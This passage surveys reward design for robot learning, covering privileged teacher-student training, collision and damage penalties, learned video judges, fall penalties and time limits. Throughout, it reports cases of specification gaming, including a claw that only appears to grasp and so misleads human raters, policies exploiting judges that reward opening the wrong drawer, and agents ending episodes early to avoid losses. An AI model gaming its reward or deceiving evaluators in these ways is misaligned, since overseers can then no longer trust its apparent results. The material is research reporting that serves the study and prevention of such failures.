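Lee and colleagues used privileged information more directly. They first trained a *teacher* policy by reinforcement learning, giving it the robot's own measurements and 71 numbers from the physics engine, including the ground heights around each foot and whether each shank and thigh was touching anything. With this information, the teacher could avoid hitting steps.

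A blind *student* then learned to imitate the teacher. The student controlled the simulated robot, and at each step the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in that situation. Training reduced

$$(\bar a - a)^2 + (\bar l - l)^2$$

where $a$ and $\bar a$ are the actions of student and teacher, and $l$ and $\bar l$ are their internal summaries of the terrain and contacts. The student had to work out its summary from past measurements. Without the second term, it did about as well on slopes but worse on steps. Because the student controlled the robot, the training data included its own collisions together with the teacher's way out of them, which probably explains the reflex for trapped feet.

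A blind policy with 0.4 s of memory, trained directly with the same reward, never learned to keep its balance. The student trained by the teacher controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure. This comparison shows that the teacher helped a great deal, but not that the contact penalty caused the direct attempt to fail, since the whole task was harder without terrain information.

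Imitation can also go wrong when the student has no information about the next step. If steps occur in 30% of strides, the teacher lifts the leg in three strides out of ten. A student that minimises squared error will lift it to 30% of the necessary height every time. If the penalty for lifting is proportional to height, this student loses 0.3 points per stride for lifting and still hits every step, for a total loss of 1.8 points per stride. A student that lifts at random as often as the teacher loses 1.35. Both do worse than a blind robot trained on the reward itself, which always lifts and loses 1 point per stride.

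A teacher that already knows the terrain also has no reason to explore it. A blind robot might benefit from tapping the ground ahead with a foot, but it won't see the teacher do this. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason that simply copying a privileged teacher doesn't teach a student to gather information.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested when imitation is better than ordinary reinforcement learning, using a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. In imitation, students that acted on the last few observations learned from teachers that had the full state. When the same action in the same state always had the same result, imitation reached the best performance on all three tasks and took less time. When the researchers added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, reinforcement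 learning overtook imitation as the noise increased. A longer memory sometimes improved reinforcement learning but did not help imitation.

Their theory suggests why. In a predictable world, each observation narrows down the state further, so a student that uses its past observations eventually has nearly as much information as the teacher. Randomness makes old observations less useful, so the student's errors persist however long its memory is. By analogy, imitation should work better on a regular staircase than on scattered rubble, where one obstacle is little help in predicting the next, but that study did not test either kind of terrain.

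Song and colleagues also found that a teacher trained for the student's exact conditions isn't always the best. With a motor noise of 0.2, students did better with some teachers trained with more noise than that, substantially for the humanoid and slightly for the dog. A teacher trained with more noise tends to act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two states makes a smaller mistake. The effect disappeared when the student's world had no noise.

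*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) instead limits the teacher's inputs. The teacher's policy receives mostly information that the student can infer, and only the critic receives additional details such as exact ground heights under the feet. The teacher performs somewhat worse as a result, but its behaviour is easier for the student to copy. The one exception is a privileged contact flag, which the teacher receives because stepping stones and balance beams require precise foot placement.

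### Whether such a penalty is a mistake

Arguably, nothing is wrong with the reward. The designer wants the robot to avoid hitting steps, and the code deducts points when it hits one. A robot that lifts its leg at every stride is making the best use of the information it has, and it loses 0.7 points compared with a robot that sees because it has no camera. Removing the penalty would hide this loss without reducing it. With steps at 30% of strides, the robot would stop lifting its leg and its score would improve from −1 to 0 per stride, but with collisions still counted, the score would fall to −1.5.

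The opposing argument is that a designer chooses the reward and the sensors together, and that a reward is meant to produce good behaviour. A penalty intended to make a robot lift its leg at steps can't do that if the robot can't sense them. It may instead make the robot lift its leg constantly or stand still, and it makes training noisier. On this view, keeping the penalty is a design error even if it describes the designer's aim perfectly.

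Whether a blind robot should stay still depends largely on whether the penalty matches the damage a contact would do. If hitting a step does 5 points' worth of damage and a stride is worth only 0.9, the robot shouldn't be walking there. But designers often adjust penalties by hand until the behaviour looks right. If someone chose 5 because smaller penalties didn't stop the strikes, the robot stays still because of that choice, and the penalty should be reduced.

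Removing or greatly reducing the penalty is right when the contact does little harm. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) deducts 8 points when the robot's body, head, hip or thigh hits something but only 0.2 when its calf does, because mild calf contact is acceptable. Removing the penalty is also reasonable when the robot would hit steps equally often whatever it did. In that case, the penalty adds noise without changing which policy is best, if all episodes are the same length. If strikes still matter to the designer, the evaluation should count them even after the training reward no longer does.

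If strikes do real harm and the right response depends on knowing where the steps are, the robot needs a better sensor. In the example, where $p$ is the share of strides with a step, perfect sight is worth

$$\min(5p,\,1) - p$$

points per stride to a robot without memory. This is 0.4 at 10%, reaches a maximum of 0.8 at 20%, and falls to zero if every stride has a step, since always lifting is then correct anyway. Engineers can estimate the corresponding figure for a real task before buying anything, by training one policy with the simulator's terrain heights and one without. If the first policy hits steps just as often, a camera is unlikely to help.

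The benefit of adding a sensor also depends on its type. A touch sensor on the shank detects a step only after the leg hits it, so it mainly makes the robot's memory more reliable. In the example with two flights of steps, memory already reduces the penalty to 0.2 points per stride, so a camera would reduce it by only another 0.1. If the same ten steps were isolated, a camera would reduce the penalty by 0.4 points per stride, while a touch sensor would not reduce it at all.

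A depth camera alone may not be enough for a robot to climb hollow stairs, whose open gaps can trap a leg. *StairMaster* (2026) trained a four-legged robot with a depth camera to climb them. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 97.5% of trials on stairs inclined at 55° and in 86.5% on a mixture of stairs. Extreme Parkour, an earlier method that also uses a depth camera, had no successful trials even with StairMaster's rewards for hollow stairs. The rewards also mattered, since removing a term for the body's pitch reduced StairMaster's success on mixed stairs to 77.2% and raised its average collision count on mixed terrain from 13 to 31.

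Cameras also fail in snow, water and dense vegetation, where Lee and colleagues' blind robot kept walking. They suggest a robot that uses vision when it is available and relies on its joint measurements when it isn't.

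## Collisions and grasps the scorer cannot see

The blind robot on the stairs lost points for contacts it couldn't sense. The reward can also fail to reflect a collision or a failed grasp. A simulator fault can cause this, as when Ant's contact forces read zero, but it can also happen in a working simulator if the reward depends on too few sensors, body parts or camera angles.

### A vacuum cleaner that drove backwards

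In the best-known example, a Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh wrote in 2018 about connecting a neural network to a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors, so that the robot would learn to get around without bumping into things. Instead, it learned to drive backwards, because a Roomba has no bumper at the back.

In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, a Roomba designer describes the robot's front bumper, which has two switches. A collision there closes one or both of them. This suits the robot's own program, whose basic behaviour is to drive forward until it hits something. But a learning algorithm can also choose reverse, and the switches stay open when the robot backs into something. A larger collision penalty wouldn't help, since it would only make driving forward less attractive.

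Smingleigh's post appears to be the first account of the story. It is an anecdote about one physical robot and includes no data or code.

### Penalties for listed body parts

The same problem can occur with simulated robots, because their collision penalties often apply only to body parts that a programmer has listed. Context7's *Isaac Gym Environments for Legged Robots*, an automatically generated guide to legged_gym, includes a sample configuration for a four-legged robot. It penalises contacts on the thighs and shanks with a weight of −1 and ends the episode if the base touches anything. Neither rule covers the hips, or the feet, which have to touch the ground. The robot can therefore bump its hips or kick the front of a step without a collision penalty.

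If the contact penalty covers only listed body parts, a policy can gain by hitting things with an unlisted part. Suppose a crate blocks half of a corridor. The robot loses 6 points of progress by walking around it. It loses only 2 points in speed by pushing past, but part of its leg presses against the crate for 20 policy steps. If that part is the shank, which is listed, the robot loses another 20 points, and the detour is better. If it is the hip, which is unlisted, the robot loses nothing more, so it will learn to push past hip first. Without any penalty, it might have pushed with either part. The shank penalty moves the collision to the hip, and a larger one would do the same. If the hip contains an expensive motor, this may be worse than having no penalty.

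A part can also go unpenalised because of its name. legged_gym applies the collision penalty to links whose names contain a listed word, and it reports no error if a word matches nothing. The sample configuration lists "shank", but its name for the lower-leg joint is `calf_joint`. If the links follow the same naming, the penalty never applies to the lower legs.

Lee and colleagues avoided both problems in ANYmal's reward by penalising contact on every part except the feet. But even a complete list of the robot's parts doesn't cover what happens to other objects. If the robot bumps a table and a vase falls off, the penalty misses the fall because no part of the robot touched the vase.

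### Damage anywhere in the scene

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, tried to score such consequences directly. Their plugin, DamageSim, gives each rigid part of every object, and of the robot, a health value that starts at 100. At each step it subtracts any new damage, and an object is only as healthy as its least healthy part. The mechanical damage in one step is

$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

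Here $F_\parallel$ is the sum of the contact forces along the part's direction of acceleration, as in a knock, and $F_\perp$ is the sum of those at right angles to it, as in a steady squeeze. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to each, $E$ is the load it can bear, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast it breaks above that load.

The formula adds the sizes of the forces because opposing forces would otherwise cancel. A gripper that presses an egg with 10 newtons from each side exerts no net force on it, but $F_\perp$ is 20. With made-up values of 1 for $\beta$, 15 for $E$ and 0.5 for $\Lambda$, the egg loses 2.5 points of health per step and is fully broken after 40 steps. The formula doesn't include the length of a step, so halving the step length would double the damage from the same squeeze unless someone also halved $\Lambda$.

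Thermal damage grows with how far an object's temperature is outside its tolerated range. Fluid damage grows with the number of liquid particles touching a part, once that number passes a threshold. DamageSim offers thermal and fluid damage only in OmniGibson, which runs on NVIDIA's Omniverse and simulates heat and liquids. Mechanical damage also works in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen that runs on MuJoCo. All mechanical scores depend on accurate contact forces.

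Balaji and colleagues built 32 household tasks around this plugin, most of them with a tempting shortcut that risks damage. They then tested GR00T, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot policy, without further training on the tasks:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on stove | 88% | 8% |
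| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach camera | 8% | 4% |

Averaged over the eight tasks, GR00T completed 60% of episodes but only 11% without damage. (Balaji and colleagues give 30 episodes per task, but the percentages fit 25 per task.) A single scrape above the threshold makes an episode unsafe, but the damage went well beyond scrapes. While GR00T was opening the microwave door, the scene's average health was 34 out of 100. On the counter-to-microwave task, every success was free of damage, yet average health was only 29, so the failed attempts must have been destructive.

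Policies became safer when Balaji and colleagues subtracted damage from the reward. For these tests, they counted a success as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A policy trained from scratch to place a plate had a safe success rate of over 80%, compared with nearly zero when trained on the task reward alone. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, but only from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box beside fragile objects.

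People have to set the thresholds for each object by hand, so the exact percentages mean little for real crockery, but the direction of the effect carried over to a real arm. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage feedback and another on a larger set from which they had removed the damaging episodes. They ran each policy for 20 trials on shelving and pouring. The first toppled something fragile, spilled water on a laptop or was otherwise unsafe in 75% of trials, and the second in 15%, though they completed the tasks about equally often (70% and 75%). *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to score robot behaviour, also found that policies that complete more tasks are not safer in the benchmarks that check safety separately from success.

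DamageSim can also help people watching a robot through a camera. During demonstrations, it displayed a health bar for each object, so an operator could notice that a wine bottle had fallen out of view behind the furniture.

### A grasp that existed only on camera

People judged the simulated claw from the first section from only one viewpoint, so they could not see that it wasn't making contact. The original account, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), explains how people's judgments became a reward. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A network learns a reward function that best explains these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on that function. The person then compares new clips, selected from those the network is least certain about.

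The method needs little human time. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, a person made about 900 such choices in under an hour, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The network therefore produced nearly all of the reward by generalising from those choices. In the claw task, neither the people nor the network used the simulator's contact report, which would have shown that the claw wasn't touching the object.

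A single image can't settle this question, because a camera discards depth. It projects a point at position $(X, Y)$ and distance $Z$ to

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. All points on the same line of sight land on the same spot in the image. If the object is 1 m from the camera and the claw hovers 10 cm in front of it, the claw covers the object much as it would in a real grasp. It looks about 11% larger, which is easy to miss. A lift would give the trick away, since the object would stay behind, but the policy had no reason to attempt one while people approved of the hovering.

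OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth by comparing the claw's position with a fixed line. They presented this as a fix for "this particular problem", and it would not reveal other problems, such as a weak grip that was about to fail. A second camera at the side would have directly shown the gap between the claw and the object.

A reward based on the simulator's exact numbers can also leave out relevant information. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face once the arm had let go. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. The height was accurate, but the reward didn't include the block's orientation.

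### What evaluators believe about the part they can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens in general when people give feedback from a partial view. They assume that an evaluator who sees only part of an episode forms a belief about the rest and judges the episode by the return it probably had. Training on enough of these judgments favours the policy with the highest *apparent* return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the highest true return, $J$. The two are related by

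$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + O - U$$

where $O$ is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate a policy's episodes, and $U$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. This is the equation from the first section, with $O - U$ as the error $D$.

*Deceptive inflation* and *overjustification* are two kinds of failure, both defined relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference and evaluators overestimate it by more. It shows overjustification if it is actually worse than the reference and evaluators underestimate it by less, typically because it spends effort making good work visible. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

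The paper's main result is that if the policy that looks best isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures relative to the one that is. Because its true return is lower than the best policy's but its apparent return is at least as high, its $O - U$ must be larger. That requires a higher $O$, a lower $U$, or both.

In a hypothetical version of the claw task, a grasp is worth 1 point, and evaluators who see the claw covering the object believe that it is a real grasp with 80% probability. One policy tries to grasp the object, succeeding 60% of the time and visibly failing otherwise. A second policy is equally skilled but then holds the object out to the side, where everyone can see it, and loses 0.1 points for the extra time. A third policy only hovers the claw over the object without trying to grasp it.

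| Policy | True return | Overestimate | Underestimate | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Grasps and displays the object | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Hovers | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The display is overjustification, since the robot gives up real return to remove the evaluators' doubt. Hovering is deceptive inflation, and it also meets the definition of overjustification because it leaves no real successes to underestimate. Training would choose hovering, although its true return is 0. If white lines let evaluators tell a real grasp from a false one every time, the apparent returns become 0.60 for the plain grasp, 0.54 for the display and 0 for hovering, so training would choose the plain grasp.

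The example assumes the evaluators' belief stays at 80% however often the claw hovers. People who found out how the episodes ended would become more suspicious, so the theory fits best when evaluators never find out. Lang and colleagues also considered a training method that corrects for what the evaluators can see, assuming this is known exactly. Sometimes the method recovers the true return up to a constant, but in other cases several returns would explain the feedback equally well.

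### Learned judges of robot success

Since about 2025, researchers have increasingly replaced human evaluators with neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output a score. Many are vision-language models, which process both images and text. These networks cost little to run and work on real robots, where no simulator can supply the position of a drawer.

Models that score robot videos can make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) gives three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics, which scored videos from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 to a video in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, and a 2 to one in which the robot did open the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey still in the air above the towel it was supposed to be placed on. The paper selected these examples, so they don't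 show how often such errors occur.

A judge's measured error rate applies only to the kind of video it was measured on. According to Wan and colleagues, one judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and videos of the same tasks generated by a world model. They also point out that accuracy on ordinary attempts overstates a judge's value as a reward, because training moves the policy towards attempts that the judge scores wrongly. When their literature search ended in July 2026, hardly anyone had studied this effect in robots.

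*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since measured this problem. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one instead. The judge, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. It looked reliable by the usual test. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was an opened upper drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The robot opened the wrong drawer in only 17% of the failures, so the overall figure hid the problem.

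Luo and colleagues then trained policies on Robometer, on a second judge called RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's own measure of task completion. They also ran some of the policies on a real arm, for 120 trials per row of this table:

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
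| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With either judge, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The task-completion reward raised success without clearly changing how often the robot opened the wrong drawer, which suggests that the judges caused the increase in wrong openings. The difference on the real arm is in the same direction but less precise (14 points, give or take about 10).

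Robometer didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. On average, it gave successes 0.64, wrong openings 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which leaves about 0.18 for attempts that achieved little. Training of this kind usually limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. For the ideal result of such training, an outcome $c$ that began with frequency $p_0(c)$ ends up with

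$$p(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}$$

where $r$ is the judge's score and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its start. When $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the overall average. Both drawers pass that test easily, so both gain at the expense of the feeble attempts.

The effect of a mistake therefore depends on how it scores against the attempts it can replace. In a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy, the policy chose cubes by position, so a wrong stack competed with a right one. Luo and colleagues predicted from the initial policy's scores which of three arrangements would go wrong. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. Stronger optimisation can also make the damage visible. In a restricted version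 of the drawer task, one training method concentrated on the highest scores, and success fell as wrong openings came to dominate.

The camera shows which drawer is open, but Robometer doesn't connect this to the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, the model still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. A second camera would be unlikely to help because, unlike with the claw, the problem isn't missing depth.

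To fix this, they copy the simulator's state after each episode, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and give Robometer newly rendered images. If the robot has pulled an upper drawer further out, the new images show that drawer in its partly open starting position, and the attempt receives little reward. Policies trained this way reached 31.3% success in simulation with 16.0% wrong openings, about the same as with the task-completion reward. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, failed because good attempts also nudge the neighbouring drawers.

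However, the repair can hide collisions from Robometer. If the robot knocks over a bottle on its way to the drawer, the bottle is standing again in the images that Robometer scores, and the robot gets its full reward. A designer who wants to penalize the collision has to deduct for it separately, based on the state of the scene before the reset.

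## Episodes ended by a fall, a drop or a time limit

The rule that ends an episode is part of the reward, even when a programmer writes it in a separate file, because it removes all the reward that would have come later. Ending early lowers the total reward if that later reward would have been positive and raises it if the later reward would have been negative, in which case a policy can learn to end episodes early.

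### Falling to stop the losses

Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points per step for using energy, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and a fall loses it 5 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, staying upright to the end scores −10 and falling at once scores −5, so the best policy is to fall immediately. If the fall penalty is 20 points instead, falling at once scores −20, and staying upright is better.

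But a robot at the start of training can't yet stay up for 100 steps. Say that when it tries, it reaches the end with probability $p$ and otherwise falls at step 50. With the penalty of 20, trying is worth

$$-10p - 25(1-p)$$

which beats falling at once only if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the robot does better by giving up sooner, although the penalty is large enough for a robot that can already balance. A penalty of 50 lowers the threshold to one ninth.

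A designer can also reward the robot for each step it stays up. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, staying up earns +10, so a large fall penalty is unnecessary. Ant's reward for staying healthy works this way.

When success ends the episode, positive rewards can teach a robot to avoid succeeding. A hobbyist trained a simulated robot to carry butter to a plate, with 2 points for arriving, a small deduction per frame and a small reward for being close to the plate. At first the reward for closeness was too high, and the robot stopped just short of the plate because arriving would have ended the episode. If waiting there earns a net 0.1 points per frame, the robot gets as many points from 20 frames of waiting as from delivering the butter.

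*Training Tips*, a page from the team behind NVIDIA's humanoid robot training toolkit, AGILE, calls an agent that ends its episodes on purpose "suicidal". When this happens, the plot of episode length drops to zero. The immediate fix is a larger penalty, but engineers have to tune it for each task, and the right size shifts during training as the robot's prospects change. The page also recommends ending an episode once a robot has fallen and can't recover, because this greatly speeds up learning. NVIDIA warns that these tips come from its own set-up and may not apply elsewhere.

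### A penalty relative to the robot's prospects

Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, explain why a fixed penalty is fragile. It has to be lower than the value of every state in which the robot could fall, where value means the reward the robot can still expect. If the robot's prospects in some state are worse than the penalty, falling pays there. Their alternative uses the critic's estimate $V$ of the state $x_T$ in which the episode ended, and changes the last reward to

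$$\hat r_T = r_T + \gamma V(x_T) - \sigma$$

for a bad ending such as a fall. The second term pays the robot what it would have expected to earn by carrying on, which makes the ending neutral. The offset $\sigma$ then makes the fall worse than carrying on. A good ending, such as reaching a goal, adds $\sigma$, and a timeout leaves it out.

If the example had no time limit and $\gamma$ were 0.99, losing 0.1 points per step forever would be worth −10. With the fixed penalty of 5, a fall would earn −5.1, which is still better than continuing. With the new rule and an offset of 5, a fall would earn $-0.1 + 0.99 \times (-10) - 5 = -15$, which is worse than continuing. Nobody would have to calculate the −10 beforehand.

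Zhao and colleagues note that an offset of 5 grows to an effective shift of 500 in the value estimates, because the critic learns from the adjusted rewards and the offset feeds back into its estimates. Ignoring other rewards, a state that always leads to a fall has to satisfy $V = -5 + 0.99V$, which gives −500, so the fall is penalized as much as losing 5 points at every step forever.

On the Booster T1, a humanoid that had to stand up from the ground, more episodes lasted until the time limit with the new rule than with a hand-tuned penalty, and results varied much less between training runs. Each method had five runs. This test covered only one task, and the comparison depends on how well the penalty was tuned. All the tasks used an offset of 5, which is possible because the program first rescales rewards to a standard size. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Algorithms* uses 1 for a robot that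 makes no progress in getting up and 2 for one that reaches its goal, so the offset may still need some tuning.

The method also relies on the critic's estimates. If they are poor, their errors enter the rewards the critic learns from and can grow. Zhao and colleagues advise reducing the offset or improving the underlying reward if the critic's error rises after the method is turned on.

### Staying upright without doing the task

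A strong fall penalty can make a robot avoid a task that puts its balance at risk. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a 1.91 m tall simulated humanoid to lift one leg by copying a hand-written reference motion. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its standing foot, so copying the pose exactly would have toppled it. The robot kept both feet on the ground instead.

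A check for falls didn't detect the problem, because a robot with both feet down doesn't fall. The training program also checked how closely the robot followed the reference, but it averaged the error over ten joints and the whole motion. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians, well below the limit of 0.25, even though the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1 radian). The program therefore raised the difficulty at every opportunity while the robot wasn't lifting its foot.

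Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none got the robot to lift its foot. A new reference motion helped, in which the robot leans 20° over its standing leg and its centre of mass is only 2 cm off. This motion kept the foot in the air throughout when it was sent straight to the motors without any learned corrections. The evidence comes from one researcher and one series of training runs, but the geometry is hard to dispute. The robot had to fall in the earlier pose, so no fall penalty of any size could have taught it to hold that pose.

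### Drops that don't count as drops

An ending rule also depends on code that detects the event. The engineer Erwin Coumans put a duck on the back of a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, hoping that the harder task would help the learned policy transfer to the real robot. If the duck fell off, the robot failed. In *Evolving Stable Strategies*, David Ha (2017) replaced the duck with a ball, which is much harder to balance. The robot let the ball slide into a hole in its body made for its legs, and carried it there as it moved across the floor.

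The ball had left the robot's back, but the program didn't register a drop. Ha doesn't describe the check in detail. A test for whether the ball had touched the floor or sunk below a certain height would miss this, but one that compared the ball's position with the top of the robot's back would detect it.

Ha used an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total score. An algorithm therefore needs only the total score, not information about individual steps, to find a gap in a detector. Ha then made the ball smaller, and the search found a policy that balanced it while walking. The same policy could also carry the duck.

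The hobbyist with the butter robot had earlier trained a simulated arm to hold a pancake in a pan. By the builder's account, the arm earned a small reward for every frame, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. The detector worked, but the arm learned to delay the landing by flinging the pancake as far as it could, which kept it in the air longer.

The builder points out that keeping the pancake in the pan would have earned more reward, but a clumsy arm may not discover that. Suppose the pan is 1 m above the floor. A pancake that slides off after half a second lands just under a second into the session, while one thrown upwards at 5 m/s stays in the air for about 1.2 seconds. Throwing therefore earns more until the arm can hold the pancake for longer than about 0.7 seconds, and the arm may have stopped attempting to hold it by then. The builder added a reward for keeping the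 pancake near the centre of the pan, and the arm then kept it there until the session ended.

In OpenAI's 2018 work on in-hand manipulation, a drop detector worked as intended. A simulated robot hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations. It earned reward for turning the block towards the target and 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points if it dropped the block. There was no penalty per step, so a hand that was stuck could hold the block still without losing points and had no reason to end the episode by dropping it. Lodging the block somewhere in the hand would not have counted as progress either, because the reward required further rotation. The policy later turned a block in a real robot hand.

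### A humanoid without a height cutoff

Walking tasks usually detect a fall by torso height. Batra and colleagues tried removing that cutoff. Their method, presented in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), looks for many ways of moving instead of a single best one. It sorts gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The standard reward still favours moving forward, staying stable and saving energy.

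The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that, without the cutoff, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself forward with its hips. It held its torso and hands in the air, and its feet almost never touched the ground, although a ground-contact share of zero for both feet had seemed impossible. Krakovna and colleagues show a similar result, in which another simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

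The cutoff had therefore served two purposes. It helped the training algorithm by ending the episode at the fall. Otherwise, if a robot walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor, the energy penalties for thrashing would count against the good steps before it. The cutoff also defined walking, since nothing else in the task required the robot to use its feet. Batra and colleagues wanted unusual gaits, so the result was a discovery for them. Anyone who removed the cutoff to let a robot practise getting up would have to define walking in the reward instead.

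### A bonus for unhealthy robots

According to the Farama Foundation, the benchmarks in Gymnasium before version 5 mistakenly gave the reward for staying healthy on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. The foundation's announcement describes the measured effect of the fix as "faster learning" but gives no figure.

The effect is probably small in ordinary use. By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the fault adds only one undeserved bonus per episode (1 point for Ant), on the step in which the robot falls. This hardly matters in a good episode of 1,000 steps, but a robot early in training that falls after 20 steps gets one twentieth of its bonuses for falling. The same mistake would be serious in a task without a height cutoff, where a robot could lie on the floor for 1,000 steps and collect 1,000 points. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5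 but keeps version 4 available for reproducing older results, so new experiments can still include the fault.

### A clock the robot cannot see

Most training episodes also end after a fixed number of steps. This time limit is an unsensed event if the robot's observations don't include a clock, because the robot can't tell how many steps are left.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue that the right way to handle a time limit depends on why it exists. If the task really ends at that time, the robot should observe how much time remains. If the limit exists only to give the robot fresh starting positions during training, the critic should ignore it, and the program should add the estimated value of the last state to the reward at a timeout. They call this method *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

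Take a robot that earns 1 point per step and could go on forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its future is worth $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a target, which consists of the next reward plus the discounted value of whatever follows. At the cutoff, the right target is

$$1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$$

If the program treats the time-limit cutoff as a failure, it counts no future reward and the target is 1. The critic is then trained toward both 100 and 1 for situations that look the same, and its estimate ends up somewhere in between.

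How far off it ends up depends on the length of the episodes. As Pardo and colleagues point out, a robot that stays in one state for an episode of $T$ steps seems to face a chance of $1/T$ of dying at each step. The critic's estimate then satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.99\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)V$$

which gives about 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 steps and only 34 for 50 steps. Short episodes are useful because they show the robot more starting positions, but without the correction they also make the future look much less valuable than it is.

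A small grid world shows how this changes behaviour. An agent can walk to a goal worth 50 points or to another worth 20. It loses 1 point with each move, and an episode lasts three steps. An agent trained in the usual way always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't arrive in time. An agent that observes the remaining time stays where it is if both goals are too far away. An agent trained with bootstrapping at the timeout heads for the goal worth 50, which is the right choice if the three-step limit applies only in training.

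### Experiments with time limits

Pardo and colleagues tested the first remedy by adding the remaining time to the robots' observations. They trained each version ten times on 19 MuJoCo tasks with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. On many tasks, the robots that observed the remaining time did better and trained more stably. The other robots often did as well at first but then stopped improving, for instance on Humanoid. As they improved, they fell less often and reached the time limit more often, so the contradictory targets became more frequent. Without discounting, training often failed completely for robots that didn't observe the remaining time.

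A robot that can observe the time can also learn to exploit the time limit. Given a clock, the Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode. This is the best policy for an episode of that length, but it is a poor one if the robot should keep going, because it would fall straight afterwards.

Two simulated robots that should keep going, Hopper and a two-legged walker, trained on episodes of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. Bootstrapping at the timeout clearly beat standard training, even when standard training used episodes of 1,000 steps. A Hopper trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, enough for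 about one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

Many algorithms store past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly, and earlier work had found that a large buffer could badly slow down learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this in a grid world with a limit of 200 steps. Once they applied the correction, bootstrapping at the timeout, the size of the buffer made almost no difference. How often an agent runs out of time changes as it learns, so old records of timeouts mislead it if it treats them as real endings.

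Standard training often works reasonably well despite these problems. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including long time limits, strong discounting and observations that indicate how much time has passed, such as the distance covered. Bootstrapping also depends on reliable value estimates, and a robot that always starts from the same position may never explore enough to provide them.

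### Termination and truncation in current libraries

Older versions of Gym reported the end of an episode with a single flag, so an algorithm couldn't tell a fall from a timeout without extra work. Gymnasium reports the two separately. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for the walking task Walker2d, an unhealthy robot triggers a *terminated* signal by default, while reaching the 1,000-step limit counts as *truncation*.

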